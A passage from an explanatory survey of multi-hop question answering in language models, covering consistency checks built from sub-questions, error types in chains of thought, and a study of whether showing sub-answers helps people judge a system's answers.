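Splitting the question badly can make a right answer look wrong. In one of Bottman and colleagues' examples, the question was which mythology the birthplace of Eutychides, an ancient Greek sculptor, belongs to. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "Greek mythology". But the second sub-question was only "What is [birthplace] a part of?" With Sicyon filled in, the model answered "Corinthia", the region of Greece where Sicyon lies. Both answers were reasonable, but the check counted them as a conflict.

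Splitting a question into sub-questions can also lose information. The poet W. B. Yeats was born in June 1865, when Andrew Johnson was president. If the first sub-question asks only for the year, the second becomes "Who was US president in 1865?", and Lincoln is also a correct answer. The first sub-question has to ask for the full date, and the second has to include it.

Both studies tested the check under favourable conditions, because people had written or verified the decompositions used in the main experiments. Madhwal and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models often struggle to write good decompositions. A deployed system would need a stronger model to decompose the questions, and some of its warnings would result from bad decompositions.

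The errors that matter most for overconfidence are those a model repeats on both routes, including false beliefs about a single fact, which recombining facts cannot expose. In the approximate counts above, GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer by both routes on 55 MuSiQue questions, nearly a third of all the answers that passed the check. Someone who treats agreement as confirmation will trust those wrong answers more after the check than before it.

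The second answer is also less useful if the first one influences it. If the user asks for the parts in the same conversation, a model that has just answered "Lincoln" may give answers that fit "Lincoln". The incremental condition prevents this by hiding the original question at every step. The assistive condition offers less protection, because the model sees the whole chain at once and could still give a final answer because it is familiar.

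Bottman and colleagues' version for reasoning models has a more serious problem of this kind. A helper model extracts the sub-questions and the bridge from the reasoning behind the direct answer. The reasoning model then answers the second sub-question with that bridge filled in. If the reasoning put Curie's birth in 1876, the recomputed answer will also start from 1876, so this version mainly tests the second hop. The researchers also excluded roughly 5% to 15% of the reasoning texts because the helper found no clear two-step chain in them.

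Checking a composed answer against its parts can still catch an error that comes from a familiar association. When asked whom the female star of *Gone with the Wind* married, the reasoning model Cogito v2.1 answered "Clark Gable", her co-star. It had correctly identified the star as Vivien Leigh, and when asked separately whom Leigh married, it named her two husbands, Herbert Leigh Holman and Laurence Olivier. Gable's name appears with Leigh's in many texts about the film, so this is the kind of error one would expect from Ni and colleagues' results. It is only one example, though, and the researchers did not measure how familiar the names were.

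For a chain of n hops, the incremental check takes n + 1 calls. The assistive version takes only two, but its second reply is longer. Both also need a way to split the question and to decide whether "NYC" and "New York City" are the same answer. The scoring rule can change the results considerably. On DROP, the correlation between operadic consistency and accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.37 when Bottman and colleagues used the standard scorer, which treats "five" and "5" as different.

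### What written reasoning still gets wrong

A chain of thought corrects most failures to combine two facts, but the reasoning can still be wrong in ways that the final answer doesn't show.

*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) classified the errors in chains of thought from six reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained to imitate R1. The models answered composed questions using documents in the prompt. After removing questions whose documents didn't contain the answer, the researchers sorted the remaining 1,080 replies by hand into seven categories.

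The researchers counted a hop each time a model moved to a different document, which isn't quite the same as one factual lookup. They classified each chain as having the right number of hops, too few or too many. For chains with the right number or too few, they also recorded whether every hop was correct. They divided chains with too many hops into those that went off track before completing the necessary steps and those that continued after completing them. A final category covered chains in which the model misread the question at the start.

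Unnecessary hops were the most persistent problem across models and datasets. They were especially common on HotpotQA, where the prompt contained distracting paragraphs. An extra hop can be harmless or even sensible, as when a model double-checks a date. Yadav and colleagues report that chains with extra hops reached the right answer less often, but harder questions may cause both the extra hops and the mistakes.

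On the easier 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, most models followed a fully correct chain of reasoning about 80% of the time. On MuSiQue, the larger models did so only 45% to 65% of the time, though they often answered correctly. The gap between answer accuracy and reasoning accuracy was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which had very high answer accuracy on MuSiQue but much less accurate reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that right answers came almost exclusively from fully correct chains. At least for R1, a right answer was weak evidence of sound reasoning.

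Automating this inspection is difficult. When the researchers gave the task to another language model, it matched the human count of hops 74% of the time and chose the same error category 50% to 75% of the time, depending on the dataset. The study didn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether a flawed chain made a model surer of its answer. Because the models could read the documents, the results also don't show how often written reasoning goes wrong when a model has to recall the facts.

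### Showing people the parts

The idea of using sub-questions to judge an answer is older than current chatbots. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) tested whether sub-questions could help people do this. Their system, a version of T5 with only 220 million parameters, read a paragraph and answered HotpotQA questions about it. It got 85% of the sub-questions right when its main answer was right, and 64% when its main answer was wrong.

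Fifty participants then predicted whether the system had answered each of 100 questions correctly. Half of its answers were wrong, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Question and system's answer | 58.2% |
| The same, plus the sub-questions | 56.6% |
| The same, plus the sub-questions and the system's answers to them | 63.5% |
| Question, sub-questions and sub-answers, but not the main answer | 53.1% |

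Seeing the sub-answers improved participants' predictions by about five percentage points, but seeing only the sub-questions didn't help. Participants still misjudged more than a third of the answers. Their predictions were worst when they saw the sub-answers without the main answer, because they had nothing to compare the sub-answers with.
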